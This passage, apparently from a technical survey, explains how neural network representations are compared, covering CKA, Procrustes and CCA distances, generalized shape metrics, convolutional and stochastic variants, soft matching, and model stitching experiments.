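With more units, the gap between CKA and Procrustes can become very wide. For 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance and a copy in which one unit's activations are ten times as large, CKA is 0.20 and the Procrustes cosine is 0.77. The enlarged unit holds about half the copy's variance, but CKA uses squared variances, so that unit accounts for nearly all of the norm of the copy's Gram matrix.

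If a layer keeps 50 of the original 100 units and has unrelated units in place of the rest, its CKA and Procrustes cosine with the original are both 0.5. This layer is more similar to the original than the layer with one enlarged unit by CKA, but less similar by the Procrustes cosine, even though the two measures have the same invariance class. Mean CCA ignores the enlargement, so it gives 1 for the layer with the enlarged unit and 0.5 for the layer with the replaced units.

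## Generalized shape metrics

In the framework of Williams and colleagues, the researcher first decides which transformations should not count as differences, then builds a distance that ignores them. This reverses the order used for the measures in the previous section, where the formula came first and determined the invariance class.

The idea comes from statistical shape analysis, a field that compares objects such as bones by the positions of matching landmarks. Two bones have the same shape if moving, turning and resizing one makes its landmarks coincide with the other's. For neural networks, the inputs serve as landmarks. Each input, such as a photograph, produces one point in each network's activation space, and the researcher looks for the alignment that brings matching points closest together.

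The researcher makes two choices. One is a preprocessing function $\phi$, which turns every representation matrix into a matrix with a standard number of columns and may also centre or rescale it. The other is a group $G$ of allowed alignments. The distance is whatever remains after the best alignment:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{T\in G}\lVert\phi(X)T-\phi(Y)\rVert.$$

A second version uses an angle instead. Here $\phi$ also rescales every matrix so that its squared entries add up to one, and

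$$\theta(X,Y)=\min_{T\in G}\arccos\,\langle\phi(X)T,\phi(Y)\rangle,$$

where $\langle A,B\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries.

Williams and colleagues proved a proposition about each version. If $G$ is a group of linear isometries, meaning linear maps that never change the distance between two matrices, then $d$ is a metric. The same condition makes $\theta$ a metric on the rescaled matrices. A metric satisfies three conditions:

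- **Equivalence:** the distance is zero exactly when some $T$ in $G$ turns $\phi(X)$ into $\phi(Y)$.
- **Symmetry:** swapping the two networks does not change the distance between them.
- **Triangle inequality:** a detour through a third network $Z$, of length $d(X,Z)+d(Z,Y)$, is never shorter than the direct route from $X$ to $Y$.

### Why the alignments must form a group of isometries

The proofs are short. To keep the notation light, let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ stand for matrices after preprocessing.

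The distance is symmetric because every $T$ in $G$ has an inverse that is also in $G$ and preserves distances, so $\lVert XT-Y\rVert=\lVert X-YT^{-1}\rVert$. If $T$ aligns $X$ to $Y$, then $T^{-1}$ aligns $Y$ to $X$ equally well, and minimizing over $G$ gives the same value in both directions.

For the triangle inequality, let $S$ be the best alignment of $X$ to $Z$, and $T$ the best alignment of $Z$ to $Y$. Their composition $ST$ is in $G$, though it may not be the best alignment of $X$ to $Y$. Therefore

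$$d(X,Y)\le\lVert XST-Y\rVert\le\lVert XST-ZT\rVert+\lVert ZT-Y\rVert=\lVert XS-Z\rVert+\lVert ZT-Y\rVert.$$

The right-hand side is $d(X,Z)+d(Z,Y)$. The middle step is the ordinary triangle inequality for matrices, and the last step holds because $T$ preserves distances.

Dropping either condition can break the result. Suppose $G$ contains only rotations of at most 30 degrees in either direction. This set contains the identity and every inverse, but two 30-degree turns make a 60-degree turn, which is not in the set. The four-input matrix $X$ from the previous section is at distance zero from a copy turned by 30 degrees, and that copy is at distance zero from one turned by 60 degrees. But $X$ and the 60-degree copy are 1.04 apart, which violates the triangle inequality.

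The invertible linear maps form a group, but not all of them are isometries. If $G$ contained all of them, the distance would be the error left by linear regression. Fitting $X$ to the half-match from the previous section leaves an error of 2, while fitting the half-match to $X$ leaves an error of 1.41, so this distance would not be symmetric.

The linear isometries on the units are exactly the orthogonal maps, so $G$ must be the orthogonal group or one of its subgroups. $G$ therefore cannot contain a stretch, and a researcher who wants to ignore stretches has to remove them in preprocessing, before alignment.

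### Permutations, rotations and stretches

When $G$ is the group of permutations and there is no preprocessing, the framework gives the permutation matching distance, which one can compute by solving a linear assignment problem.

With column centring and all orthogonal maps, the generalized shape metric is Procrustes distance. The best map is again $Q=UV^{\top}$, where $X^{\top}Y=U\Sigma V^{\top}$. Minimizing $\lVert XQ-Y\rVert$ is equivalent to maximizing $\langle XQ,Y\rangle$, which equals $\sum_i\sigma_i z_{ii}$, where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$ and $z_{ii}$ are the diagonal entries of the orthogonal matrix $Z=V^{\top}Q^{\top}U$. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds one, so the sum is largest when $Z$ is the identity, which gives $Q=UV^{\top}$.

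To ignore all invertible linear maps, the researcher whitens each matrix before aligning it. Whitening rescales the principal directions until they all have the same variance:

$$\phi_0(X)=X(X^{\top}X)^{-1/2}.$$

If $Y=XA$ for an invertible matrix $A$, then the columns of the whitened matrices $\phi_0(X)$ and $\phi_0(Y)$ span the same space, so $\phi_0(Y)=\phi_0(X)B$ for some matrix $B$. Both whitened matrices have perpendicular columns of length one, so $B^{\top}B$ is the identity and $B$ is orthogonal. Whitening therefore turns an arbitrary invertible map into a rotation or reflection, which the Procrustes step removes.

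CCA is Procrustes alignment of whitened data. Mean CCA is the cosine of the angle between the aligned representations, so $\arccos$ of mean CCA is a metric.

### Partial whitening

Full whitening often works badly in practice. Some directions in a layer may have almost no variance, and whitening inflates their noise until it counts as much as any signal. If a direction has no variance at all, $(X^{\top}X)^{-1/2}$ does not exist. Williams and colleagues therefore defined a family of preprocessing functions with a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

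$$\phi_\alpha(X)=X\big(\alpha I+(1-\alpha)(X^{\top}X)^{-1/2}\big).$$

At $\alpha=0$ this fully whitens the matrix, and the angle is the CCA angle. At $\alpha=1$ it leaves the matrix unchanged, and the angle is the Procrustes angle. In between, it changes each singular value $s$ to $\alpha s+(1-\alpha)$, so large and small singular values move closer together without becoming equal.

The angle between $X$ and the stretched copy from the previous section is 0 degrees at $\alpha=0$, 6.8 degrees at $\alpha=0.1$, 20.3 degrees at $\alpha=0.5$ and 26.6 degrees at $\alpha=1$. Lowering $\alpha$ reduces the penalty for a stretch, but the metric ignores the stretch only when $\alpha$ is zero. Klabunde and colleagues therefore list the metric as invariant to orthogonal maps and shifts for every positive $\alpha$.

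The CCA and Procrustes angles, at the two endpoints, ignore isotropic scaling. The angles for $0<\alpha<1$ depend on the units of measurement, because the formula adds a multiple of $s$ to a constant. Multiplying both $X$ and the stretched copy by ten raises their angle at $\alpha=0.5$ from 20.3 to 25.8 degrees. Repeating every input 100 times has the same effect, because the entries of $X^{\top}X$ are sums over inputs. A researcher can avoid both problems by scaling every matrix to the same total variance before applying $\phi_\alpha$.

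A reported value of $\alpha$ is also hard to interpret without its formula. The supplement to the 2021 paper uses a version based on ridge-regularized CCA, in which $s$ becomes $s/\sqrt{(1-\alpha)s^2+\alpha}$. The results at $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$ are the same, but at $\alpha=0.5$ this version puts the stretched copy only 5 degrees from $X$.

### How often ordinary scores break the triangle inequality

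Researchers often turn a similarity score into a dissimilarity by subtracting it from one. This can break the triangle inequality even for networks with a single unit. Suppose the activations of units A and B have a correlation of about 0.87, as do those of B and C, while those of A and C have a correlation of 0.5. Subtracting from one gives a distance of 0.5 between A and C, which is more than the sum of the other two distances, 0.13 + 0.13 = 0.26. Taking $\arccos$ of the correlations instead gives 30, 30 and 60 degrees, which satisfy the inequality.

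Violations of the triangle inequality are worst for similar networks. When an angle $\theta$ is small, $1-\cos\theta$ is close to $\theta^2/2$, and squared distances can violate the inequality. Williams and colleagues therefore expected violations in large collections of similar representations. They tested recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain, made while the animals watched a film, and 2,000 image classifiers from NAS-Bench-101, a database of network architectures trained on CIFAR-10.

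With distance defined as one minus the similarity score at $\alpha=1$, 17 of 1,128 pairs of brain regions violated the triangle inequality, meaning that at least one detour through a third region was shorter than the direct distance. Among the classifiers, measured at the first layer, 10,128 of 100,000 randomly sampled pairs violated it. RSA with Spearman correlation produced violations for 14 of the 1,128 brain-region pairs.

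A violation matters when a later analysis assumes true distances, as many clustering and nearest-neighbour methods do. Williams and colleagues used hierarchical clustering to build one tree of brain regions from the angle and another from the uncorrected score, and the two trees were about 85% similar. This is a moderate difference, given that both trees came from the same alignments and only the final step differed ($\arccos$ or subtraction).

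True distances also made it possible to place each brain region or network as a point in Euclidean space. With about 20 dimensions, 95% of the distances were within about 5% of the originals for the brain regions, and within about 10% for the classifiers. The classifiers' positions predicted their test accuracy moderately well, even at the first layer, which had the same architecture in every network.

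CKA fits the same scheme, although its formula involves no alignment and no explicit group $G$. It is the cosine of the angle between two Gram matrices, so $\arccos$ of CKA is also a metric. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022) used this angle in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* to trace how a representation changes from layer to layer.

The three conditions alone do not make a distance informative. A function that returns 0 for equivalent representations and 1 for all others satisfies them, but it makes all non-equivalent representations equally far apart. Lange and colleagues therefore also required that the distance between two points equal the length of the shortest path between them, or a limit of such lengths. The Procrustes angle and the CKA angle both have this property, so researchers can use them to find intermediate representations and measure the direction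 in which a layer moves. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026) uses the Procrustes angle in this way.

### Convolutional layers

So far, each column of a representation matrix has stood for one unit. In a convolutional layer, the researcher has to decide what counts as a unit. The layer applies the same filters at every position of an image, and each filter produces one channel, so the layer's output for one image is a height by width by channels array. An 8 by 8 layer with 64 channels, for example, gives 4,096 numbers per image.

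The simplest approach is to flatten the array so that each image becomes one row of 4,096 values. Procrustes alignment then searches all orthogonal maps in 4,096 dimensions, the group $O(4096)$. An orthogonal map in $D$ dimensions has $D(D-1)/2$ degrees of freedom, one for each pair of axes it can rotate into each other. For the flattened layer, that is 8,386,560 degrees of freedom.

Most of these maps make no sense for an image. Bansal and colleagues give the example of shuffling the pixels in the same way in every image. The shuffle permutes the flattened columns, which is an orthogonal map, so it changes neither CKA nor flattened Procrustes distance. It would change the next layer's output, though, because a 3 by 3 filter combines each position with its neighbours, and after the shuffle those neighbours come from unrelated parts of the image.

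Williams and colleagues' convolutional metric keeps the positions separate. Let $x_{iabk}$ be the activation for image $i$ at height $a$, width $b$ and channel $k$. The metric treats two layers as equivalent when

$$y_{iabk}=\sum_{l}x_{i,\,a+s,\,b+t,\,l}\,Q_{lk}$$

for some orthogonal matrix $Q$ and some pair of shifts $s$ and $t$, with positions wrapping around at the edges. The matrix mixes the channels in the same way at every position, and the shifts move the whole picture by the same amount for every image. These maps are a group of isometries, so the result is a metric.

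The convolutional metric ignores shifts because an idealized convolutional layer shifts its output whenever its input shifts. In a test on images made of stacked handwritten digits, this metric treated shifted copies as equivalent but distinguished images with scrambled positions. The flattened metric treated both the shifted and the scrambled images as equivalent.

Searching for the best shift is slow, and when Williams and colleagues tried every shift between layers of two CIFAR-10 networks, the best one was usually close to zero. They therefore also defined a stricter version that allows only channel rotations. Ordinary Procrustes alignment can compute it once the data is reshaped so that each position in each image has its own row and each channel has its own column. With 10,000 images, the 8 by 8 layer becomes a matrix with 640,000 rows and 64 columns, and the alignment searches $O(64)$,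 which has only 2,016 degrees of freedom.

The channel-only version suits stitching because its best alignment is a valid stitcher. Convolutional networks are usually stitched with a 1×1 convolution, which multiplies the channel activations at every position by the same matrix $M$. On the reshaped matrix $X$, this is the product $XM$. Channel-only Procrustes considers the same products but restricts $M$ to be orthogonal. A 1×1 convolution can also reproduce the metric's centring, because the metric subtracts one mean per channel and the convolution can add one constant per channel.

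A flattened measure does not match 1×1 stitching in this way. It gives a perfect score to a layer and a copy with its positions shuffled, but a 1×1 stitcher cannot undo the shuffle because it cannot move activity from one position to another.

| Comparison, for an 8 by 8 layer with 64 channels | Linear maps ignored or allowed | Degrees of freedom | Covers any shuffle of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
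| Flattened, fully whitened | All invertible maps of 4,096 columns | 16,777,216 | Yes |
| Flattened Procrustes | Orthogonal maps of 4,096 columns | 8,386,560 | Yes |
| Convolutional metric with shifts | Orthogonal maps of channels, 64 possible shifts | 2,016 | No |
| Channel-only Procrustes | Orthogonal maps of channels | 2,016 | No |
| 1×1 convolutional stitcher | All linear maps of channels | 4,096 | No |

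The 1×1 stitcher can still apply maps that channel-only Procrustes does not ignore, because $M$ may stretch some channels more than others. Restricting the stitcher to orthogonal maps removes this mismatch, as does whitening the channels, which makes the metric ignore every invertible $M$.

The version with shifts also doesn't match stitching with a 1×1 convolution, which cannot undo a shift. A larger filter can undo a small shift, except at the edges. Bansal and colleagues tried stitchers with filters from 1×1 to 9×9 on pairs of CIFAR-10 networks and found that filter size had little effect on the stitched network's test error. This agrees with the finding that the best shifts are near zero. Separately trained networks seem to keep information about each part of an image in roughly the same place.

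Papers differ in how they treat positions. Lange and colleagues flattened their convolutional layers. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) avoids flattening because its measures are meant to ignore reordered or rescaled channels but not rearranged positions. Two papers can therefore report "CKA" or "Procrustes distance" for the same layer but use measures with very different invariance classes.

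### How many inputs a distance needs

A larger group makes it easier for the alignment to fit chance patterns in the chosen inputs. With few inputs, the best alignment makes two networks look closer than they are, and the measured distance rises with the number of inputs.

Williams and colleagues measured how many inputs the distances need to settle, using two CIFAR-10 networks. The convolutional distance needed fewer than the flattened one, which was still rising with all 10,000 test images. They also compared metrics that ignore permutations, orthogonal maps or invertible linear maps, plus a partially whitened metric with $\alpha=0.5$. The metrics with looser notions of equivalence again needed more inputs.

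*Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) bounds the error in estimating Procrustes distance from limited samples. The error comes mainly from the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$. Even if two layers are unrelated, chance correlations make these values positive, and adding them up makes the layers look similar.

For $p$ units and $n$ inputs, they proved that the error in the squared distance, divided by $p$, shrinks at least as fast as $p/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also constructed a case in which it shrinks only as fast as $\sqrt{p/n}$. Halving the error can therefore take four times as many inputs. To keep this error the same when the number of units doubles takes at least twice as many inputs in the constructed case, and four times as many are enough in general.

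Their constructed case implies that two layers, each with $p$ independent units of equal variance, have a measured Procrustes cosine of about $0.85\sqrt{p/n}$ when the number of inputs $n$ is much larger than $p$, although the true value is zero. With 10,000 inputs, that is 0.07 for 64 units and 0.19 for 512.

Pospisil and colleagues proposed another estimator, which lets the researcher cap the bias but increases the variance. They tested it on recordings from mouse visual cortex, using groups of 40 neurons and 400 images. When the two groups saw different images, so that their true similarity was zero, the new estimator gave a value near zero and the standard one gave a value that was too high. When the true similarity was one, the standard estimator did better, and the new one's confidence intervals covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The new estimator is therefore most useful for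 checking whether a low or moderate similarity is real.

They saw the same upward bias in the standard estimator with two ResNet-50 image classifiers. The size of the bias depended on how evenly the variance was spread over directions. With a small set of inputs, one pair of networks can therefore look more similar than another only because its variance is spread differently.

### Noisy responses

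The distances above assume that a network always gives the same response to the same input, but brains and some artificial networks do not. Averaging responses over repetitions removes this noise, but the noise affects how well the next stage can tell two inputs apart.

Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks*, extended the framework by replacing each point with a probability distribution. They measure the distance between the two networks' response distributions for each input, average the squared distances over inputs, and choose one alignment in $G$, shared across all inputs, that minimizes this average. They proved that the result is a metric if $G$ is a group of isometries for the chosen distance between distributions.

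One suitable choice is the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least effort needed to move one distribution onto the other, as if each were a pile of earth. For Gaussian distributions with means $\mu_i$ and covariances $\Sigma_i$, its square is

$$\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\min_U\lVert\Sigma_1^{1/2}-\Sigma_2^{1/2}U\rVert^2,$$

where $U$ runs over the orthogonal maps. The first term compares average responses and the second compares noise. Duong and colleagues also used a weight called $\alpha$, from 0 to 2, to emphasize one term or the other. It has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ of partial whitening.

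With orthogonal maps as $G$, the new metric still ignores rotations but takes the noise into account. Duong and colleagues tested this on 99 artificial networks with the same average responses but different amounts and directions of noise, after rotating each network at random. CKA, RSA and CCA could not recover the differences, while the new metric arranged the networks in the grid used to generate them. In a collection of 1,800 trained variational autoencoders, which encode each image as a distribution, a network's nearest neighbours predicted many of its training settings more accurately when the distance included the noise.

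### Layers of unequal width

The framework requires matrices with the same number of columns. Padding the narrower matrix with columns of zeros works for orthogonal maps, but it works less well for permutations because it matches every extra unit in the wider layer to a column of zeros.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, replaced one-to-one pairs with fractional ones. Suppose one layer has two units and the other has three. Each unit in the first layer holds half of the total weight, and each unit in the second must receive a third. A unit in the first layer might send a third to one partner and the remaining sixth to another. If $P_{ij}$ is the weight sent from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $x_i$ and $y_j$ are their columns of activations, the distance is

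$$d_{\mathrm{soft}}(X,Y)=\sqrt{\min_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^2}.$$

This is a Wasserstein distance between two collections of units, and therefore a metric. If both layers have $p$ units, some optimal plan matches them one to one, and the distance equals the permutation matching distance divided by $\sqrt p$. The soft matching distance doesn't change when units are permuted, but it can change when the representation is rotated. It also doesn't change when every unit in a layer is duplicated, because the layer still contains the same units in the same proportions.

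The older approach of pairing each unit with its most correlated partner also handles unequal widths, but it favours wide layers. In an example from Khosla and Williams, two three-unit layers are uncorrelated with each other, and a six-unit layer contains copies of all their units. The older approach gives each small layer a perfect score with the large one, even though the small layers score zero with each other. Soft matching gives each small layer a score of 0.5 with the large one.

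Later work builds on the method. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses soft matching alongside zero-padded Procrustes and linear regression. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) applies fractional matching to layers as well as units, so researchers can compare whole networks of different depths.

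Because soft matching is sensitive to rotations, Khosla and Williams could use it to test whether the individual units of trained networks have anything in common. They gradually rotated one network's activations towards a random orientation and compared them with another network's activations at each step. The matching score was highest before the rotation and fell steadily as the rotation increased. If the networks shared only their overall geometry, the starting orientation would have been no better than any other.

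They found this in early and late layers, and for networks that differed in starting weights, architecture or training data. The match between units was far from exact, but it was better than chance, and no measure that ignores rotations could have detected it. Khosla and Williams suggest the nonlinearity may be the cause. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating its inputs can change its output even though the rotation leaves all distances between the inputs unchanged.

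## Stitching and the maps it allows

Unlike the alignments in a shape metric, the maps in a stitching family do not have to form a group of isometries. Stitching evaluates the best of these maps by the receiver's performance on the task.

Let $S$ be the stitching family and $L$ the loss or error on the task. As before, $r_A$ and $r_B$ give the activations of the source and the receiver, and $h_B$ is the receiver's head. The stitching penalty is

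$$\Delta_S(A\to B)=\inf_{s\in S}L(h_B\circ s\circ r_A)-L(h_B\circ r_B).$$

Functions joined by $\circ$ apply from right to left, and the infimum is the lowest loss that the maps in $S$ can reach or approach. Bansal and colleagues define the penalty this way, but they cannot check every map in $S$, so they train one stitcher on the training images and measure its penalty on the test images. If training misses the best map, the measured penalty is too high.

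A negative penalty means that the source's layers serve the head better than the layers they replaced. (The sentence in Bansal and colleagues' paper that interprets the sign has it backwards, but their experiments use it as here.)

Other papers use different baselines. Csiszárik and colleagues report the stitched network's accuracy as a percentage of the receiver's, while *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* subtracts the stitched network's accuracy from the average accuracy of the two original networks. If the source scores 90%, the receiver 80% and the stitched network 82%, the penalty is −2 points against the receiver but 3 points against the average.

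Almudévar and Ortega proved that when $L$ is cross-entropy, the penalty, with negative values set to zero, equals the information about the label that the head can extract from the receiver's activations but not from the source's through any map in $S$. This quantity depends on the direction of the stitch. They trained stitchers in both directions for 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. The difference in relative accuracy between directions was most often near zero, but it was large for many pairs, so they recommend reporting the worse direction.

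The penalty also depends on the task. In the same study, with the same source and receiver layers, stitched networks kept more of their accuracy when sorting CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad classes than into 100 narrow ones.

### From the identity to nonlinear maps

The table lists the common families of maps for a layer of 64 units, roughly from strict to loose. Each map acts on one row $x$ of the representation matrix.

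| Family | Map | Degrees of freedom | Group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | $x$ | 0 | Yes |
| Permutation | $xP$ | 0 (but 64! choices) | Yes |
| Permutation with positive scaling | $xPD$ | 64 | Yes |
| Orthogonal | $xQ$ | 2,016 | Yes |
| Low-rank (rank at most 8) | $xUV$ | 960 | No |
| Sparse (at most 640 nonzero weights) | $xM$ | 640 | No |
| Affine, or 1×1 convolution | $xM+b$ | 4,160 | No |
| Two-layer perceptron, 64 hidden units | $\mathrm{ReLU}(xW_1+b_1)W_2+b_2$ | about 8,300 | No |

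$P$ reorders the units, $D$ multiplies each unit by its own positive number, and $Q$ is orthogonal. The low-rank map reduces 64 numbers to 8 with the matrix $U$ and expands them again with $V$.

If one family contains another, the larger family's penalty cannot be higher, because the infimum runs over more maps. The affine family contains all the linear families in the table, but those linear families are not all nested. The permutation-and-scaling family includes a map that stretches one unit, which the orthogonal family lacks, and the orthogonal family includes a 45-degree rotation, which the permutation-and-scaling family lacks. The rank-8 family doesn't contain even the identity.

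The identity map usually fails badly. Csiszárik and colleagues joined separately trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with no map between them and measured the cross-entropy between the hybrid's output and the receiver's. It averaged 6.99 for one architecture and 4.69 for another, both worse than the 2.30 that comes from assigning every class a probability of 10%.

Permutations with positive scaling suit ReLU networks, because applying such a map before a ReLU has the same effect as applying it afterwards. Most stitching studies use affine maps, such as the 1×1 convolutions described earlier. In a transformer, the stitcher applies the same map to every token. Bansal and colleagues chose these affine maps partly because a neighbouring layer can absorb them, so the stitched network has the same architecture as the receiver.

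### Which changes leave the penalty the same

Suppose we transform the source's activations by a map $g$, so that $r_A$ becomes $g\circ r_A$. The stitched network is now $h_B\circ s\circ g\circ r_A$. The maps available between the original activations and the head are therefore

$$S\circ g=\{s\circ g: s\in S\}.$$

If $S\circ g=S$, the infimum runs over the same maps as before, and the penalty does not change.

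When $S$ is a group, this condition holds exactly when $g$ is in $S$. It holds for members of $S$ for the same reason that Procrustes distance is invariant. Conversely, $S$ contains the identity, so $S\circ g$ contains $g$ and can equal $S$ only if $g$ is in $S$.

The condition holds for every invertible affine $g$, even though the affine maps are not a group, because some have no inverse. Any affine stitcher $s$ equals $(s\circ g^{-1})\circ g$, and $s\circ g^{-1}$ is also affine. The same argument covers low-rank stitchers when $g$ is linear, since multiplying by an invertible matrix does not change a matrix's rank. It also covers two-layer perceptrons, which can absorb $g^{-1}$ into their first layer. For sparse stitchers, the condition holds when $g$ reorders the units or rescales them separately, but a rotation would generally make zero entries of the stitching matrix nonzero.

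A rank-8 stitcher, an affine stitcher and a perceptron therefore all give penalties that are invariant to invertible linear maps of the source, but their penalties may be very different. The rank-8 family has this invariance even though it contains no invertible maps of 64 units.

If $g$ has no inverse, it may destroy information. For example, setting one unit to zero gives an affine stitcher fewer ways to use the source, so the penalty can rise but not fall. Bansal and colleagues consider adding 1,000 units of random noise to a representation. It is useful to allow maps that discard directions because they can ignore such noise. An affine stitcher can give all the added units zero weight, so the best achievable loss is no worse than before.

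Changing the receiver's coordinates is different because the head must change too. If $r_B$ becomes $g\circ r_B$ for an invertible $g$, the head must become $h_B\circ g^{-1}$ for the receiver to compute the same function. The stitched network is then $h_B\circ g^{-1}\circ s\circ r_A$, and the penalty stays the same if $g^{-1}\circ S=S$.

Suppose instead that we transform $r_B$ by $g$ but leave the head unchanged. The stitched network does not use $r_B$, so its loss stays the same. The intact receiver becomes $h_B\circ g\circ r_B$, which will usually perform worse, and the penalty then falls only because the baseline's loss has risen. A similarity measure's invariance to changes in $Y$ therefore corresponds to changing the receiver's coordinates and adjusting the head to compensate.

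### Two ways to fit the stitcher

Direct matching uses only recorded activations:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record the matrices $A$ and $B$. For convolutional layers, give each position in each image its own row.
2. Find the matrix $M$ in the chosen family that minimizes $\lVert AM-B\rVert$.
3. Insert $M$ between the source and the head, and measure the stitched network's performance.

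Csiszárik and colleagues list three families for which step 2 has an exact solution. For all linear maps, it is the least squares solution

$$M_{\mathrm{LS}}=A^{+}B,$$

where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which equals $(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$ when the columns of $A$ are linearly independent. Adding a column of ones to $A$ gives the best affine map. For orthogonal maps, the solution is the Procrustes alignment derived earlier.

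For maps of rank at most $k$, take the singular value decomposition of the least squares prediction, $AM_{\mathrm{LS}}=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and keep the first $k$ columns of $V$:

$$M_k=M_{\mathrm{LS}}V_kV_k^{\top}.$$

This works because the least squares residual is perpendicular to everything that $A$ can produce, so

$$\lVert AM-B\rVert^2=\lVert AM-AM_{\mathrm{LS}}\rVert^2+\lVert AM_{\mathrm{LS}}-B\rVert^2.$$

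Only the first term depends on $M$. The best rank-$k$ approximation of $AM_{\mathrm{LS}}$ keeps the $k$ singular directions with the largest singular values, and $AM_k$ is that approximation.

A small error does not guarantee that the head will work. Suppose the source's activations are the four-input matrix $X$ from earlier, and the receiver's are its stretched copy, with the first unit tripled. Least squares triples the first unit and fits perfectly. The best orthogonal map is the identity, with an error of 2.83. The best rank-one map triples the first unit and deletes the second, with an error of 1.41. But it sends the third and fourth inputs to the same point, so no head could tell them apart. The orthogonal map keeps them separate, even though its error is twice as large.

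Task loss matching takes the head into account:

1. Choose a starting stitcher, either at random or by direct matching.
2. Pass a batch of inputs through the source, the stitcher and the head.
3. Compare the output with the correct labels or with the intact receiver's output, and compute the loss.
4. Send the gradient of the loss back through the head, and update only the stitcher's weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops falling.

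Csiszárik and colleagues used the receiver's outputs as the target, and using the labels instead gave very similar results. The starting point mattered more. They trained stitchers from 50 random starts and 50 least squares starts. Most reached similar accuracy, but some of the random starts got stuck in poor solutions, while the least squares starts did consistently well.

Least squares gives the smallest possible squared error, so task loss matching that starts from it can only move the activations farther from the receiver's. Lenc and Vedaldi found a similar conflict in 2014, when they fitted maps to undo the effect of flipping a photograph upside down. From the third convolutional layer of AlexNet onwards, maps fitted to the task gave much lower classification error than maps fitted to the activations, but reproduced the activations less closely.

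### What each restriction costs

Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two methods on pairs of networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. On CIFAR-10, they trained Tiny-10, a plain ten-layer convolutional network, and ResNet-20, which has connections that skip layers. They trained a larger network, Inception V1, to recognize 40 attributes of faces in the CelebA dataset.

With affine stitchers and task loss matching, the stitched ResNet-20 nearly recovered the receiver's accuracy at most layers. The worst position, after the first convolution, gave 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Least squares matching did much worse and collapsed at several layers, although it worked fairly well in the first half of ResNet-20 and almost everywhere in Tiny-10. Both methods chose from the same affine maps, and task loss matching found suitable maps where least squares did not, so a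 collapse under least squares does not show that the representations are incompatible.

Csiszárik and colleagues significantly improved the direct method's performance on Tiny-10 by giving more weight to errors on strongly active units. Weighting errors by how sensitive the receiver's output was to each unit gave no consistent gain, even though these weights seem to better reflect which errors matter for the output.

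The Inception results look better than they are because always guessing the more common answer for each attribute would give 87.6% of the receiver's accuracy. Between two CelebA networks, stitching kept at least 98.7% of that accuracy with least squares and at least 99.8% with task loss matching. When the source was a network trained on ImageNet instead, the worst layers kept 93.5% and 97.0%, respectively. These worst ImageNet stitches recovered about half of the receiver's advantage over the guessing baseline with least squares and about three quarters with task loss matching.

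Csiszárik and colleagues limited the stitcher's rank to 4, 8 or 16 in Tiny-10, whose layers have 16 to 64 channels. Task loss matching clearly outperformed direct matching at the same rank. Direct matching keeps the directions with the most predicted variance, which are not always the ones the head relies on. A low-rank direct match may therefore perform poorly because it kept the wrong directions rather than too few.

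For sparse stitchers, they added a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights,

$$\lVert AM-B\rVert+\alpha\sum_{i,j}|m_{ij}|,$$

or the same penalty to the task loss, and set weights below 0.0001 to zero. As $\alpha$ grew, more weights vanished. Direct matching broke down when about 80% to 90% of the weights were zero, while task loss matching still found a usable map.

At 80% to 90% sparsity, a map between layers of 64 channels would combine about 6 to 13 source channels into each output channel. A permutation is sparser, with 98.4% of its weights equal to zero. Csiszárik and colleagues conclude that the two networks' units do not usually match one to one, although a fairly sparse mixture can be enough for stitching.

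The successful stitchers were not always similar to each other. Csiszárik and colleagues took pairs of well-performing stitchers $M_1$ and $M_2$ at the same layer of Tiny-10 and tested the mixtures $\lambda M_1+(1-\lambda)M_2$. The mixtures performed about as well as the originals at most layers, but not at the first three. It is therefore risky to infer which units correspond from the weights of one fitted stitcher, at least in early layers.

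The width of the networks also mattered. Relative accuracy rose as Csiszárik and colleagues widened both ResNet-20 networks up to fourfold.

### Different training, and no training at all

Bansal and colleagues asked how different two networks' training can be before affine stitching fails. They began with pairs that differed only in their random seeds, using architectures including ResNets of several widths and depths, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. At every layer they tested, stitching added at most about 3 percentage points of error on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on separate halves of the data gave a similar result.

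"Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations" calls two networks "stitching-connected" if they can be stitched with a low penalty at every layer, and conjectures that this holds for almost any two networks that the same training procedure produces. Many other solutions fit the training data equally well, so the conjecture is about which of them training tends to find.

Bansal and colleagues next compared networks trained by different methods. Self-supervised learning trains a network on images without labels, for example by making it give similar representations to two crops of the same photograph. They stitched ResNet-50 networks trained with three such methods (SimCLR, SwAV and DINO) into one trained with labels on ImageNet, and the penalty was at most about 5 points. In a smaller CIFAR-10 experiment with SimCLR, stitching worked in both directions, with penalties in the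 same range as those for two different seeds.

Poor labels hurt performance more, but mainly in later layers. Bansal and colleagues trained some networks only to separate animals from objects, and others with 10%, 50% or 100% of the labels randomized, then stitched them into a normal ten-class network. The first half of their layers worked as well as the ten-class network's own, except when all the labels were random.

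Stitching in layers from a better source network could improve the receiver. Layers from a network trained on 25,000 images lowered the error of one trained on 10,000, and training the source longer or making it wider had similar effects. A negative stitching penalty, which means the stitched network has lower error than the receiver, can therefore show which of two representations is better, unlike a symmetric similarity score.

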